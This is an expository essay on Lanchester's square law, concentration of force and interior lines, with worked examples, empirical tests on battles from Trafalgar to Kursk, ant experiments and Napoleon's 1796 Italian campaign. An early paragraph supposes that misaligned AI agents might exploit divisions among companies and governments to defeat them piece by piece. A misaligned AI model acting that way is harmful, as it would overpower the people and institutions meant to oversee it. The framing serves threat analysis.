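# Concentration of force, interior lines and defeat in detail against a divided opponent

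## How dividing an enemy changes the odds

Defeat in detail means beating the separated parts of an enemy one after another; "in detail" has its old sense of "piece by piece". Outnumbered generals have often hoped to win this way, because an army too weak to face its whole opponent may still be stronger than each part. If the parts stay separated long enough, the smaller army can, in principle, destroy them all. Napoleon made his reputation this way in northern Italy in 1796.

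Concentration of force means bringing most of one's strength against a part of the enemy's. Its purpose is local superiority, which is having more strength than the enemy where the fighting happens, whatever the overall totals. The overall ratio of forces can therefore favor one side while the local ratio favors the other. The separated parts of a side need some time before they can fight together, called their time to combine, and the smaller army has to defeat them separately within that time. The time to combine depends on distance, speed and cohesion, which is how far the parts share information, follow one plan and come to each other's aid.

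The same broad pattern applies beyond war to any fast, united actor facing slow, divided opponents, and AI may be a new example. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, often with many copies running at once. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Misaligned agents might be able to exploit divisions among companies and governments as generals have exploited divisions among armies. Whether they could depends partly on how the strategy works in war, and explaining that starts with some arithmetic.

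### The square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out the arithmetic and published it in articles in October 1914 and then in the book *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Military writers already agreed that concentration mattered, but Lanchester wanted to know why and by how much.

His answer starts with weapons. In a battle of swords and axes, one man ordinarily faces one man. Even if a general masses twice the enemy's numbers on part of the field, both sides have about the same number of men fighting there while the line holds. With rifles, everyone within range can shoot at once, so each man on the smaller side comes under heavier fire than each man on the larger side. The smaller side therefore shrinks faster, which weakens its fire and makes it shrink faster still.

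To put this in symbols, let B and R stand for the numbers of Blue and Red units still fighting at a given moment. Let k stand for effectiveness, the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units, and suppose for now that both sides have the same k. The two attrition equations are then

dB/dt = −kR

dR/dt = −kB

Blue and Red each lose units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units shooting at them.

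In a very short interval Δt, Blue loses kRΔt units and Red loses kBΔt. When a number B falls by a small amount x, its square falls by 2Bx (the leftover term, x², is too small to matter). B² therefore falls by 2B × kRΔt, and R² falls by 2R × kBΔt. Both products equal 2kBRΔt, so the two squares shrink by the same amount and the difference between them, B² − R², stays constant throughout the battle.

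Lanchester used a picture to prove that the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays constant. Losses take a long thin strip off the larger square and a short thick strip off the smaller, and the strips have equal areas. If 100 Blues meet 60 Reds and each unit destroys one hundredth of an enemy unit per round, the difference of squares begins at 10,000 − 3,600 = 6,400. After one round, 99.4 Blues and 59 Reds remain, and the difference is 6,399.36. The slight drop comes from dividing time into rounds. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the exact rule for this case: each round multiplies the difference by one minus the product of the two sides' effectiveness, here 0.9999.

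If a Blue force of B units fights a smaller Red force of R units until Red has none left, Blue ends with √(B² − R²) units.

If the sides differ in effectiveness, with b for each Blue unit and r for each Red one, the same steps show that bB² − rR² stays constant. This is the square law: under aimed fire, a force's fighting strength is the effectiveness of its units times the square of their number. Doubling every unit's effectiveness therefore doubles the force's strength, while doubling the number of units quadruples it. Lanchester's example is a machine-gunner who can do as much damage in a given time as 16 riflemen. Under the square law, it takes 250 such gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, rather than the 63 or so that their rate of damage alone would suggest. Each gunner draws the fire that would have been spread over four riflemen, so he lasts a quarter as long and does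 only four times as much damage in total as one rifleman.

Lanchester expected readers to object that morale, leadership and luck make such calculation ridiculous. He replied that everyone already counts the troops on each side, which is also mathematics, only cruder. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. Horwood, MacKay and Price find that air combat, the case Lanchester had in mind, does not obey a tactical square law.

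### One hundred against two sixties

Suppose 100 Blue units meet 120 Red units of equal effectiveness. If Red fights united, it wins with √(14,400 − 10,000), or about 66, units left.

Now suppose Red has split into two forces of 60, and Blue fights them one at a time. Blue outnumbers Red 1.67 to 1 in the first fight and has √(10,000 − 3,600) = 80 units left. It outnumbers Red 1.33 to 1 in the second and has √(6,400 − 3,600), or about 53, left. Red loses all its units, although it started with a fifth more than Blue and each was as effective as a Blue unit.

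In one of Lanchester's examples, 1,000 Blues fight 500 Reds and then another 500. Blue loses about 134 men in the first fight and 293 in the whole campaign, and Red is annihilated. If the Reds had fought together, the two sides would have been evenly matched. In his other example, an army of 50,000 fights armies of 40,000 and 30,000 in turn. The sides are then equal, because 40² + 30² = 50². If the two smaller armies join first, they have an advantage of 70² to 50², or 49 to 25, which is nearly two to one.

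That second example contains the general rule. An army that meets the enemy's parts in turn has to beat the sum of their squares, where an army that meets them together has to beat the square of their sum. For N equal parts of a Red force R, the sum of the squares is N × (R/N)², which is R²/N. In MacKay's phrasing, an N-fold division cuts Red's fighting strength N-fold. Blue wins if B² is greater than R²/N, that is, if

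R/B < √N

If Red is split into two parts, Blue can beat a Red force up to 1.41 times its own size. With three parts the limit is 1.73, with four it is 2, and with nine it is 3. To beat a Red force twice as large, Blue needs it split into four times as many parts. Blue also has to fight all the battles without giving Red time to regroup, and the later ones take longer. In the example above, the second fight lasts about 40 per cent longer than the first, against the same number of Reds, because only 80 Blues are shooting.

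If Red divides its force, it does better with unequal parts. A Red force of 120 that keeps 100 together and detaches 20 still beats Blue's 100, since 100² + 20² is greater than 100². It loses if it splits into 90 and 30. Equal parts are the worst division, and Lanchester's figures imply that a side split into two equal parts needs about 41 per cent more units than it would if united.

Differences in effectiveness change the limit but not its form, so Blue wins if R/B is less than the square root of (N × b/r). In MacKay's worked example, Red has twice as many units as Green, but each Green unit is three times as effective. If Red fights united, it wins, because its fighting strength is 4 (2² × 1) against Green's 3 (1² × 3). If Red fights as two equal halves, one after the other, it loses, and Green keeps almost 60 per cent of its original force.

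### Fights in which division changes nothing

All of this depends on aimed fire. In hand-to-hand combat as Lanchester pictured it, a fight is a collection of duels, and between equals about as many duels go one way as the other. If 1,000 Blues meet 500 Reds, they lose about 500 men in destroying them, and the second battle starts at 500 against 500. Blue has gained nothing by catching Red in two parts. (Lanchester conceded in a footnote that this is not strictly true, because the last few men of a beaten force face more than one attacker each.)

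Artillery that shells an area without seeing individual targets gives the same result for a different reason. A side's losses rise with the number of enemy guns and also with its own numbers, because a shell that lands at random is more likely to hit someone in a crowded field. Losses on each side are therefore proportional to B × R. If the weapons are equally good, both sides lose units at the same rate, so B − R stays constant instead of B² − R². Under this linear law, which applies to hand-to-hand combat and unaimed fire, fighting strength is proportional to numbers.

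On these terms, the 120 Reds in the example beat the 100 Blues if they fight united, and have 20 left. If they are divided, the first 60 Reds die and leave 40 Blues, and the second 60 then beat those 40, so the Reds still have 20 left.

An army facing defeat in detail has a reason to make its enemy fire blindly, and the enemy has a reason to get back to aimed fire. MacKay points out that under unaimed fire, a force is harder to hurt the more widely it disperses. A commander might hide tanks along the edge of a wood so that the enemy can only fire blindly at the whole of it. Once the enemy learns to aim at them, the dispersed tanks are a divided force and need to be able to regroup quickly. Lanchester worked out the opposite manoeuvre, in which a force gains by switching to aimed fire. If both sides fire at areas from long range, 100 machine-gunners will destroy 1,200 riflemen, losing one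 gunner for every 16 riflemen. The riflemen's best course is to charge. Even if they lose half their number on the way, the surviving 600 can pick out individual gunners at close range, where they have the advantage because 600² exceeds 16 × 100².

The square law may not apply to a small but far more effective force, even with aimed fire. MacKay considers a force so outnumbered that its units always have targets, while most of the enemy cannot get into action. At least in the early stages, numbers then matter no more than under the linear law, and the smaller, better force can win fights it would lose under the square law.

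Division also changes nothing if both sides divide in the same way. If Blue splits into two groups of 50, and each fights one of the Red groups of 60 at the same time, each battle leaves about 33 Reds, or 66 in total, the same as in the united battle. MacKay compares this with Galileo's argument about falling cannonballs, arguing that an imaginary line through the middle of any battle does not alter its course, and that making the line real does not either. Blue's advantage in the earlier example came from staying whole while Red was divided, and from using the same units twice.

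### Several battles at once

In *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields*, Slavík and Švígler (2026) study a commander who must divide a fixed force among several battlefields before the fighting starts, knowing how many enemies are on each. The fights are simultaneous and nobody can move between battlefields once they begin, so the commander cannot defeat one enemy group and then use the same units against another.

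Slavík and Švígler mainly ask how to destroy as many enemy units as possible. Each battlefield has a threshold, the smallest force that eliminates every enemy unit there. Under the square law, the damage done below that threshold is convex, meaning each additional unit adds more enemy losses than the one before. Sixty Blues sent against 60 Reds destroy all of them, whereas 30 Blues destroy only about eight. It is therefore better to bring one battlefield up to its threshold before assigning units to another. They prove that there is always a best allocation in which every battlefield receives either nothing or exactly its threshold, except for at most one, which gets the remainder.

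With two battlefields, this leaves only two ways of dividing the force to compare. If 100 Blues fight two Red forces of 60 at the same time, the better division under their formula is to send 60 Blues against one and 40 against the other, which destroys about 75 Reds. An even split destroys about 54. Blue loses its entire force either way, whereas fighting the same enemies in turn would have destroyed all 120 Reds and left 53 Blues standing. Concentration improves the exchange in simultaneous battles, but Blue needs time between the fights to turn defeat into victory.

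The best allocation also depends on the commander's aim, and it can be counterintuitive. Against forces of 101 and 20, a Blue force of 100 does the most damage by sending everyone against the 101, even though it will narrowly lose that battle and could easily have beaten the 20. A commander who wants to win as many battlefields as possible should instead meet the smallest thresholds first. One who must commit the whole force and wants the most survivors should send everyone to the battlefield with the lowest threshold.

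Slavík and Švígler show that with many battlefields, choosing which to fill so as to maximise enemy losses is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the length of the problem's description. Their proof uses an old puzzle called Subset Sum, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to exactly a given target. In the proof, the numbers on the list become the thresholds and the target becomes the size of the Blue force. Any battlefield that gets less than its threshold wastes some of the units sent there, so Blue can destroy as many enemies as it has units only if some set of thresholds adds up exactly to its total. Anyone who could always find the best allocation could therefore always solve the puzzle.

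NP-hardness should give a divided defender little comfort, because it concerns the worst cases. When the force and the thresholds are whole numbers, Slavík and Švígler give an exact method whose number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the force and to the square of the number of battlefields. For 100 battlefields and 1,000 units, that is on the order of ten million steps, which a computer can do quickly. Under the linear law, simply sorting the battlefields by relative effectiveness gives the answer.

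### When the second force arrives early

In practice, the second part of a divided force rarely waits until the first is beaten. Suppose Red's second force of sixty arrives while Blue is still fighting the first. The following calculation finds how late it can arrive and still prevent Red's defeat. The calculation is original to this report and uses Lanchester's equations with the same effectiveness, k, for both sides.

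The quantity to watch is Blue's lead, B − R. Blue shrinks at the rate kR and Red at the rate kB, so the lead grows at the rate k(B − R), in proportion to its own size, like money at compound interest. If Blue starts with B units against a first Red force of R₁, its lead after a time t is (B − R₁)e^(kt). When the second force R₂ arrives, it joins whatever is left of the first, and the two together outnumber Blue if R₂ is larger than Blue's lead at that moment. The break-even time therefore satisfies

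(B − R₁)e^(kt) = R₂

With 100 Blues and two Red forces of 60, this becomes 40e^(kt) = 60, so e^(kt) is 1.5. If the first fight ran to its end, 80 Blues and no Reds would remain, so 40e^(kt) would be 80 and e^(kt) would be 2. The break-even point therefore comes at ln 1.5 / ln 2, or about 58 per cent, of the time Blue needs to destroy the first Red force. At that point about 83 Blues face 23 surviving Reds and 60 fresh ones, so the two sides are equal. If the second force arrives earlier, Red wins.

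The first sixty can thus lose well over half its units and still hold out long enough. How long it must hold depends strongly on the overall ratio. If Red has 110 units in two halves, the second half must arrive within the first third of the fight. With 130 units, it can arrive until about 80 per cent of the fight has passed, and with 140, until nearly the end. A Blue army close to the √2 limit can win only if the second force effectively stays away until the first is destroyed.

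The formula assumes that the newcomers arrive together and that Blue stays to fight them, but an army that sees a column approaching can sometimes break off the fight. Under the linear law, the newcomers' time of arrival would not affect the result.

### Interior lines and the central position

The smaller army must be able to reach each part of the enemy before the parts reach each other. Antoine-Henri Jomini, a Swiss officer who served under Napoleon and became the most widely read military theorist of the nineteenth century, built much of his system on this. In *The Art of War* he defined interior lines as those that let a general concentrate and manoeuvre his whole force before the enemy can bring a larger one against him. An army on exterior lines operates on both of its enemy's flanks at once, so its parts must travel or communicate further to act together. A general usually gains interior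 lines by taking a central position between two enemy armies, where he can attack either one while holding off the other.

A containing force is a small detachment that delays one part of the enemy while the main force fights another. Jomini gives the example of two armies of 100 battalions each. A general who leaves 20 battalions to observe and deceive half of the enemy can bring 80 against the other 50.

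Under the square law, Blue can sacrifice up to 15 of its 100 units in such a detachment and still win the campaign. If Blue leaves 10 units to delay the second Red sixty, the remaining 90 destroy the first sixty and have 67 left. Even if Red wipes out the detachment without loss, those 67 beat the second sixty and end with 30. These figures and those in the table below are again the author's own.

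A simple map shows where the time comes from. Put Blue on a straight road, halfway between a western and an eastern Red army of 60 each. Everyone covers 15 miles in twenty-four hours. Blue marches against the western army, which waits for it, and the eastern army sets out at the same moment to help. If each Red army begins 30 miles from Blue, Blue arrives after two days and the eastern army, with 60 miles to go, after four. Blue has two days alone with the western army. Halve the distances and it has one day. Suppose too that Blue needs one day to destroy the first sixty:

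| Distance from Blue to each Red army | Time Blue has alone with the first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 miles | 2 days | Blue wins, about 53 left |
| 15 miles | 1 day | Blue wins, about 53 left |
| 10 miles | 16 hours | Blue wins, about 24 left |
| 7.5 miles | 12 hours | Red wins, about 24 left |
| In contact | none | Red wins, about 66 left |

The armies are the same in every row. The central position stops being an advantage somewhere just under nine miles, and if Blue is still there when both Red armies make contact, it is fighting 120 units with 100. Speed matters as much as distance, so Jomini's definition is sensibly based on time. If the Red armies could move twice as fast as Blue, the eastern one would arrive at the same time as Blue at any distance, and Blue's central position would give it no advantage.

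The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who fought against Napoleon, was less devoted to the subject, but he argued in *On War* that the advantage of interior lines grows with the distances involved. An army in the middle gains little time over a few thousand yards, where the enemy can see what it is doing. Over several days' march it gains a great deal of time and can usually hide its movement for at least a day, or for weeks if only a detachment is moving. On the map above, one day's concealment would give Blue enough time at any distance.

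He also recognised the advantages of the surrounding side. Converging forces can catch the enemy in a crossfire, strike the same troops from several directions and cut off their retreat. These advantages are greatest at short range, where those of interior lines are smallest. Across a whole theatre of war, nobody can fire on an enemy from both sides, and roads are hard to block. As the ring closes, the army in the middle no longer has time to beat one opponent before the next arrives, and it begins to take fire from all sides with no clear way out.

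Clausewitz thought that position decides nothing without a victory in battle, and that a general confident of winning can march straight through his opponents' clever arrangements. Jomini doubted that the method would work as well for very large armies. He thought a central force of 100,000 could expect to beat three armies of about 33,000 in succession, but 400,000 men facing three armies of 135,000 would be harder to feed and slower to turn around, and an army of 135,000 would be big enough to survive a defeat and join its neighbours.

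Both men had Napoleon's 1813 campaign in Germany in mind. In August and September, as the balance of numbers shifted against him, he moved back and forth between the converging allied armies, in Clausewitz's words "as if he had been pent up in a cage". By October he was waiting for them at Leipzig, in an angle between three rivers.

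## Does the square law fit real fights? Trafalgar, later battles and ants

Lanchester expected the square law to fit battles at sea better than battles on land, because fleets have no trenches and naval gunners always aim at a particular ship. The historical example he calculated in *Aircraft in Warfare* was Horatio Nelson's plan for the battle of Trafalgar, where the British fought the combined fleets of France and Spain in 1805.

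### Trafalgar

For most of the eighteenth century, fleets fought in parallel lines, ship against ship. In 1782 George Rodney cut through the French line at the battle of the Saintes and concentrated on its centre and rear. By 1805 the tactic was familiar enough for the French admiral Villeneuve to warn his staff that Nelson would try to break their line, envelop the rear and overpower any ships he could isolate.

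Nelson's memorandum of 9 October assumed 40 British ships of the line against 46. Sixteen would cut the enemy line near its centre, and another sixteen would break through about twelve ships from the rear. The remaining eight would attack just ahead of the centre to stop the leading half of the line (the van) from turning back to help.

Lanchester counted the enemy as two halves of 23. The 32 ships in the main columns outnumber the rear half by 1.39 to 1, which gives them nearly twice its fighting strength under the square law. The sums of squares for the whole plan are

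British: 32² + 8² = 1,088

Combined fleet: 23² + 23² = 1,058

The British total is higher by 30, so if the fleets fought to the last ship, the British would have √30, or between five and six, ships left. In an old-fashioned line battle, the figures would be 1,600 against 2,116, and the combined fleet would win with about 23 ships left. Lanchester was struck that Nelson had cut the enemy into equal halves, the worst possible division for the enemy, and had sent almost exactly the force needed to beat both. He wondered whether Nelson knew some equivalent of the square law, but conceded in a footnote that experience could have led to the same numbers, which seems more likely.

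These sums leave out time. Under Lanchester's own equations, if all ships are equal, the van would destroy the eight British ships in about 40 per cent of the time that the other 32 need to destroy the rear, and would lose only one or two ships. If the van reached the main fight before about 97 per cent of the time needed to destroy the rear had passed, the British would lose. The plan therefore depended on the van being slow, which Nelson could count on. Lanchester notes that a line of sailing ships often took hours to turn and come within range, and that in light winds the crews might have to use rowing boats to turn their ships.

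On 21 October Nelson had 27 ships against 33, slightly worse odds than he had planned for. He attacked in two columns, without the small third column in his plan. Lanchester thought the faint wind alone was enough to keep the enemy van out of the fight. According to the educational site Awesome Stories, the combined fleet lost 18 ships and the British lost none.

The British took or destroyed 18 ships at Trafalgar without losing one, a better result than the square law predicts for ships of equal quality. If the attack cut the enemy line in half, the local ratio was about 1.6 to 1, and the British should have lost five or six ships in destroying the first half. Better gunnery and seamanship must account for much of the difference. Lanchester doubted that these would have saved Nelson in a line battle, but under his law 27 British ships could match 33 enemy ships if each was only about 50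 per cent more effective. Given the one-sided result, the British may well have had that advantage. Nelson's plan worked, but his fleet might have won without it, so Trafalgar is weak evidence for the square law.

### Forces break before they are destroyed

Morale also played a part. The Naval Review's *The Nelson Touch* describes Nelson's reputation after his victory at the Nile as a weapon in itself. It also argues that the first raking broadside, fired along the length of an enemy ship, destroyed the crew's cohesion and ability to resist.

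In Lanchester's equations, fighting continues until one side has nobody left, but real forces usually break long before then. Losses can become extremely unequal once a force breaks. At Tippermuir in 1644, Montrose's Royalists routed a Covenanter militia, inflicting about 3,000 casualties and suffering one, which was allegedly self-inflicted. Lawrence (2009) left the battle off his chart in *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios* because the losses were so unequal.

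The level of loss that stops troops from fighting is hard to determine. US Army doctrine assumes 10 per cent casualties for artillery fire that "neutralizes" a target, or puts it out of action for a time. The military historian Trevor Dupuy objected that no historical evidence supported this figure or showed that any particular level of loss was necessary. He thought the time over which the casualties occurred probably mattered more.

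When part of a divided enemy breaks and flees, it can help or hurt the army trying to defeat that enemy in detail. Suppose 100 Blues fight the first of two groups of 60 Reds, and the Reds break after losing 20. Blue has about 89 left, rather than the 80 it would have after a fight to the finish, and the fight takes less than a third as long, so Blue can turn on the second group much sooner. But 40 Reds have escaped, and if they rally and join the second group, Blue's 89 face 100.

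### The value of division under other exponents

To test the square law against data, researchers need a formula that allows for other laws too. MacKay describes one that Bracken proposed in 1995, when he was studying the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45:

dB/dt = −r × B^q × R^p

dR/dt = −b × R^q × B^p

Here p measures how strongly a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers, and q how strongly they depend on its own. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating, as for the square law, shows that bB^a − rR^a stays constant, where

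a = 1 + p − q

Fighting strength is therefore effectiveness times numbers to the power a. Aimed fire has p = 1 and q = 0, so a is 2. Unaimed fire has p = q = 1, so a is 1. (MacKay's paper prints 0 for unaimed fire, but this is a slip. His own formula gives 1, and Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021), in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, derive the same linear law.)

The exponent determines what an army gains by catching its enemy in pieces. If a Red force R fights in N equal parts, one after another, Blue has to beat N × (R/N)^a with B^a. With equal effectiveness, Blue wins if

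R/B < N^((a−1)/a)

At a = 2 this is the familiar √N. The table applies other exponents to Red forces in two equal halves.

| Exponent a | Largest Red force that 100 Blues can beat | Result of 100 Blues against two sixties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141 | Blue wins, about 53 left |
| 1.5 | 126 | Blue wins, about 17 left |
| 1 | 100 | Red wins, 20 left |
| 0.7 | 74 | Red wins, about 27 left |

At a = 1.5, dividing Red still helps Blue, but to beat a force twice its size Blue needs that force split into eight parts rather than four. At a = 1 division makes no difference, and below 1 it helps Red. At a = 0.7, the 120 Reds have about six men left if they fight united, but 27 if they fight as two groups of 60. This happens because, when a is below 1, adding men to a force raises its own losses more than it raises the enemy's, so it is better to have a small force at the front.

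Cangiotti and colleagues' equations cover a related case, in which one army fires blindly at two allied armies in different places at the same time. It splits its fire equally between them and needs more than twice their combined strength to win.

### Iwo Jima, Kursk and the Ardennes

In 1954 J. H. Engel published the classic test of the square law, comparing it with daily figures for American troops in the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima. Janice Fain, a physicist whose article appears in The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester Equations*, calls the fit between computed and actual casualties reasonable. In 2022 Stymfal refitted the battle and obtained an R² of 0.994 for the square law. (R² measures how much of the variation a model accounts for. A perfect fit scores 1, a model no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.) But the linear law scored 0.903, and a logarithmic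 law, under which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, scored 0.941. Three such different laws all fit well, so the battle does little to show which is right. The data also record only the American side's strength.

Daily figures for both sides are available for two weeks of the Battle of Kursk, which German and Soviet armies fought in July 1943. Turkes in 2000, and Lucas and Turkes in 2004, found that none of Lanchester's basic laws described the battle's casualties adequately. Splitting the battle into phases and weighting the different kinds of force did not make the laws fit adequately either.

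Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, gave the square law a more demanding test on both battles. They predicted each next day's strength by fitting the law to all the earlier days, then repeated this using only the last two days and only the last three. They also tested their own model, which is based on the principle of least action in physics. The table gives the range of R² for daily losses.

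| Battle and side | Square law | Least-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, American | 0.57 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Kursk, Soviet | −0.93 to −0.10 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Kursk, German | −9.96 to −0.61 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

At Kursk, the square law predicted daily losses less accurately than guessing the average every day. Its forecasts of total strength were off by an average of about 1 to 3 per cent, but only because an army of that size loses a small part of its strength in a day.

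In its simplest form, the least-action model predicts that a force will shrink by the same fraction tomorrow as it did today, without using the enemy's numbers. Its good fit therefore doesn't support any law about the value of numbers.

Bracken, Fricker, and Lucas and Turkes also fitted models to the Ardennes, some of them leaving p and q free. MacKay reports that work on these battles has produced "an enormous variety" of best-fitting values, depending on the battle and on how the researchers measured numbers and effectiveness. In the Ardennes, for example, the Allies had about 0.8 support soldiers for every fighting soldier and the Germans about 0.5, so counting support troops shifts the ratio of forces by a fifth in the Allies' favour. MacKay concludes that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle. The Dupuy Institute, a research group whose Christopher Lawrence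 managed the building of the Ardennes and Kursk databases, says that the Lanchester equations failed on both.

### Hundreds of battles

Other researchers have compared the results of many battles rather than following one through time. D. Willard did this in 1962 for land battles from 1618 to 1905. He fitted a line relating the logarithm of the ratio of the two sides' casualties to the logarithm of the ratio of their numbers. Under the square law, an army with twice the enemy's numbers should inflict twice the casualties it suffers, other things equal, so the line's slope is 1. Under the linear law the slope is 0. (Fain's article swaps these values, but its equation gives them as here.) The slope is p − q, and adding 1 gives the exponent a.

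Willard's slopes were all negative, ranging from −0.27 to −0.87, so larger armies did worse, on average, in the exchange of casualties. Fain repeated the calculation on 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44, which typically lasted two or three days. She expected a better fit because the troops were in combat for more of the time, but her slope was −0.594 and the line explained only about 7 per cent of the variation. She then replaced raw numbers with scores that also allowed for weapons, terrain, weather, posture and, where the records permitted, morale and leadership. The slope rose to 0.466, but the line still explained only about 9 per cent of the variation, and Fain thought the adjustment distorted Lanchester's idea.

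Dean Hartley later estimated p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, according to a report by Lucas and Dinges that MacKay cites. The Dupuy Institute says Hartley used a database of about 600 engagements compiled by Trevor Dupuy's companies. It says Robert Helmbold, who also tested Lanchester's laws, used an earlier version with coding errors. Their results are therefore not independent. The oldest estimate in this group is by M. Osipov, a Russian who published equations similar to Lanchester's in 1915, apparently without knowing of Lanchester's work. He tested his equations on historical battles and used the power 3/2 where Lanchester used the square.

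| Researcher | Battles | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| Osipov | Historical battles before 1915 | 1.5 |
| Willard | Land battles, 1618–1905 | Mostly about 0.5 |
| Fain, raw numbers | 60 engagements in Italy, 1943–44 | 0.41 |
| Fain, adjusted scores | The same | 1.47 |
| Hartley | A range of battles | 0.70 |

The values below 1 probably reflect how commanders choose their numbers, rather than an advantage in being caught in two halves, which is what the values would imply if taken literally. An attacker gathers a large force because the defender holds a strong position, and then loses heavily because the position is strong. Comparing raw numbers across battles therefore makes the large force look like the cause of the losses. Fain's slope changed from negative to positive once she allowed for such circumstances, as one would expect if this were happening.

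Lawrence relied on the scatter of points rather than a fitted line. He plotted the ratio of attackers to defenders against the ratio of their casualties for 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and 628 engagements from 1904 to 1991, and concluded that the data were mostly noise. He also found no significant change after 1900, which he counts against Lanchester's contrast between ancient and modern warfare. That isn't a fair test of the contrast, because Lanchester's ancient soldiers fought hand to hand and European armies already used firearms by 1600. Lawrence's case against a simple link between numbers and losses is stronger, although the institute does not release the modern data and has its own casualty model.

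Numbers do have some connection with victory. In figures that The Dupuy Institute reproduces from Lawrence's book *War by Numbers*, attackers who at least equalled the defenders in number won 278 of 408 engagements (68 per cent), while outnumbered attackers won 89 of 156 (57 per cent). The gap is surprisingly small, but here too the choice of battle matters, since an outnumbered general will usually attack only if he has some other reason to expect success.

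### From parts of a battle to the whole

The square law may fit parts of a battle even when it fits the whole battle poorly. Fain sorted her engagements by the kind of defence and tentatively found that different laws fitted each kind. When troops attacked a fortified position, the square law fitted the attackers' losses better and the linear law fitted the defenders' losses better, which is consistent with defenders being able to aim and attackers not. In delaying actions, the square law fitted both sides' losses better.

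The square law could hold in every sector of a front without holding for the front as a whole. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, assumes that it holds in each sector. If both sides spread their troops evenly, the whole front then obeys a square law too. When they don't, which is usual, the overall result depends on strategy, command, and how quickly each side can move its reserves compared with how long the fighting lasts.

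Davis's model also measures the benefit of concentration. Suppose the defenders' prepared positions are so good that an attacker needs three times their strength in a sector to break even. An attacker who concentrates on a few sectors and only feints in the others can typically break even with about 1.5 times the defenders' strength overall. In mobile fighting where the defence has no particular advantage, the figure may fall to 0.8 or 0.9, so even an outnumbered attacker can win. But if the defenders can easily break off the battle, gather their forces and fight again, much of the benefit disappears.

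Air defenders may do better without massing their aircraft. In *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, Horwood and colleagues find a persistent difference between attack and defence in data from several air campaigns. They argue that defenders, especially outnumbered ones, should disperse their fighters and commit them sparingly, citing the Battle of Britain as an example.

Chance is another difficulty, particularly in small battles, because the square law describes an average and can't account for early luck. Lanchester noticed that when two forces are equal, any advantage either gains tends to grow. Brian McCue finds in *Beyond Lanchester*, as described by The Dupuy Institute, that this instability makes the final state predicted by the square law one of the least likely outcomes.

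### Ants, monkeys and a computer game

Biologists can repeat ant fights on different ground, which nobody can do with Kursk. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* describes two extremes of animal battle, which correspond to Lanchester's two laws. At one extreme, animals fight a series of duels while the larger group's surplus members wait at the side. At the other, groups attack isolated opponents.

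The kind of fight may depend on the ground. In a tunnel, a large group cannot surround a small one, so the fight becomes a series of duels. The biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge therefore predicted that open ground would favour numbers and complicated ground would favour strong individuals. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested this prediction in two ways in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*.

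They began with the strategy game *Age of Empires II*, in which they could build maps, choose soldiers and fight computer-run opponents. According to *Ant warfare*, an account of the work from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, their small armies consisted of Teutonic Knights, a strong type of infantry. Small armies of strong soldiers were more effective on complex battlefields. The researchers then set small groups of large ants against large groups of small ones, and the large ants also did better in complex surroundings. The study's published data include ten filmed trials and a separate record of baseline mortality.

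These experiments support the reasoning behind Lanchester's two laws better than most of the military data do, because the researchers controlled the ground instead of having to guess at its effect. They establish that numbers matter more in the open, but not that fighting strength there increases with the square of numbers.

In fights between wild animal groups, experience and coordination can matter as well as numbers. Green, Thompson and Cant (2022) analysed 19 years of fights between groups of banded mongooses in *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success*. The best predictors of victory were the number of males in a group and the age of its oldest male, who may help because he has fought so often.

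*Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* bears more directly on division, though the groups it describes scatter without an opponent dividing them. In the studies it reviews, larger animal groups usually win, but vervet monkeys are an exception. Their larger groups spread out more, and spread-out groups were less likely to win encounters. The paper's mathematical model shows that the difficulty of coordinating a scattered group can cancel the whole advantage of its size.

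### What defenders of the law reply

MacKay accepts that the square law fits battle records poorly, but he thinks this is to be expected. The law assumes that both sides keep all their units fighting, without tactics, until one side is destroyed. Few people keep accurate daily records during that kind of slaughter. Any good records are more likely to describe a series of small engagements, to which a single equation should not apply.

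Lanchester expressed similar reservations in 1914. He wrote that the law does not hold for a small force that is concealed or dug in, or when the larger force cannot bring its weapons to bear. On this view, the law describes what follows from certain conditions of engagement and was never meant to forecast particular battles. MacKay says that teachers of military tactics still value it because it makes people think carefully about those conditions.

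The reply is reasonable, but it makes the law almost impossible to refute with a battle, since anyone can say afterwards that the conditions were wrong. It also means that a general cannot take √N as the size of enemy he can safely attack. If his whole force will not be able to reach the isolated part of the enemy and aim at it, he should expect much less from catching the enemy divided. MacKay, Price and Wood use the law in roughly this way in their study of the battle of Jutland in 1916, combining it with the geometry of the two fleets and the commanders' decisions that produced it.

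## Italy, 1796: two allied armies beaten in turn

In March 1796 the French government gave command of its Army of Italy to Napoleon Bonaparte, a 26-year-old general who had never led an army. Whole battalions had no shoes, and many men had no muskets. The army held a strip of coast from Nice almost to Genoa, with British frigates on one side and mountains on the other. Beyond the mountains stood two allied armies. Michelangelo Colli commanded the army of the Kingdom of Sardinia, usually called Piedmontese after Piedmont, its main territory, and covered the kingdom's capital, Turin. To the east, the 72-year-old Johann Beaulieu commanded the Austrians and covered Milan.

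Rodriguez (1987), in *How to Maximize the Advantages of Interior Lines at the Operational Level*, counts 38,000 French against 25,000 Piedmontese and 35,000 Austrians, so the allies outnumbered the French by 1.58 to 1. Under the square law, an army can beat two equal enemy forces in turn only if their combined strength is less than √2, or about 1.41, times its own. The allied armies were unequal, which makes the requirement slightly higher. The French would have needed √(25,000² + 35,000²), or about 43,000 men, to beat both in turn.

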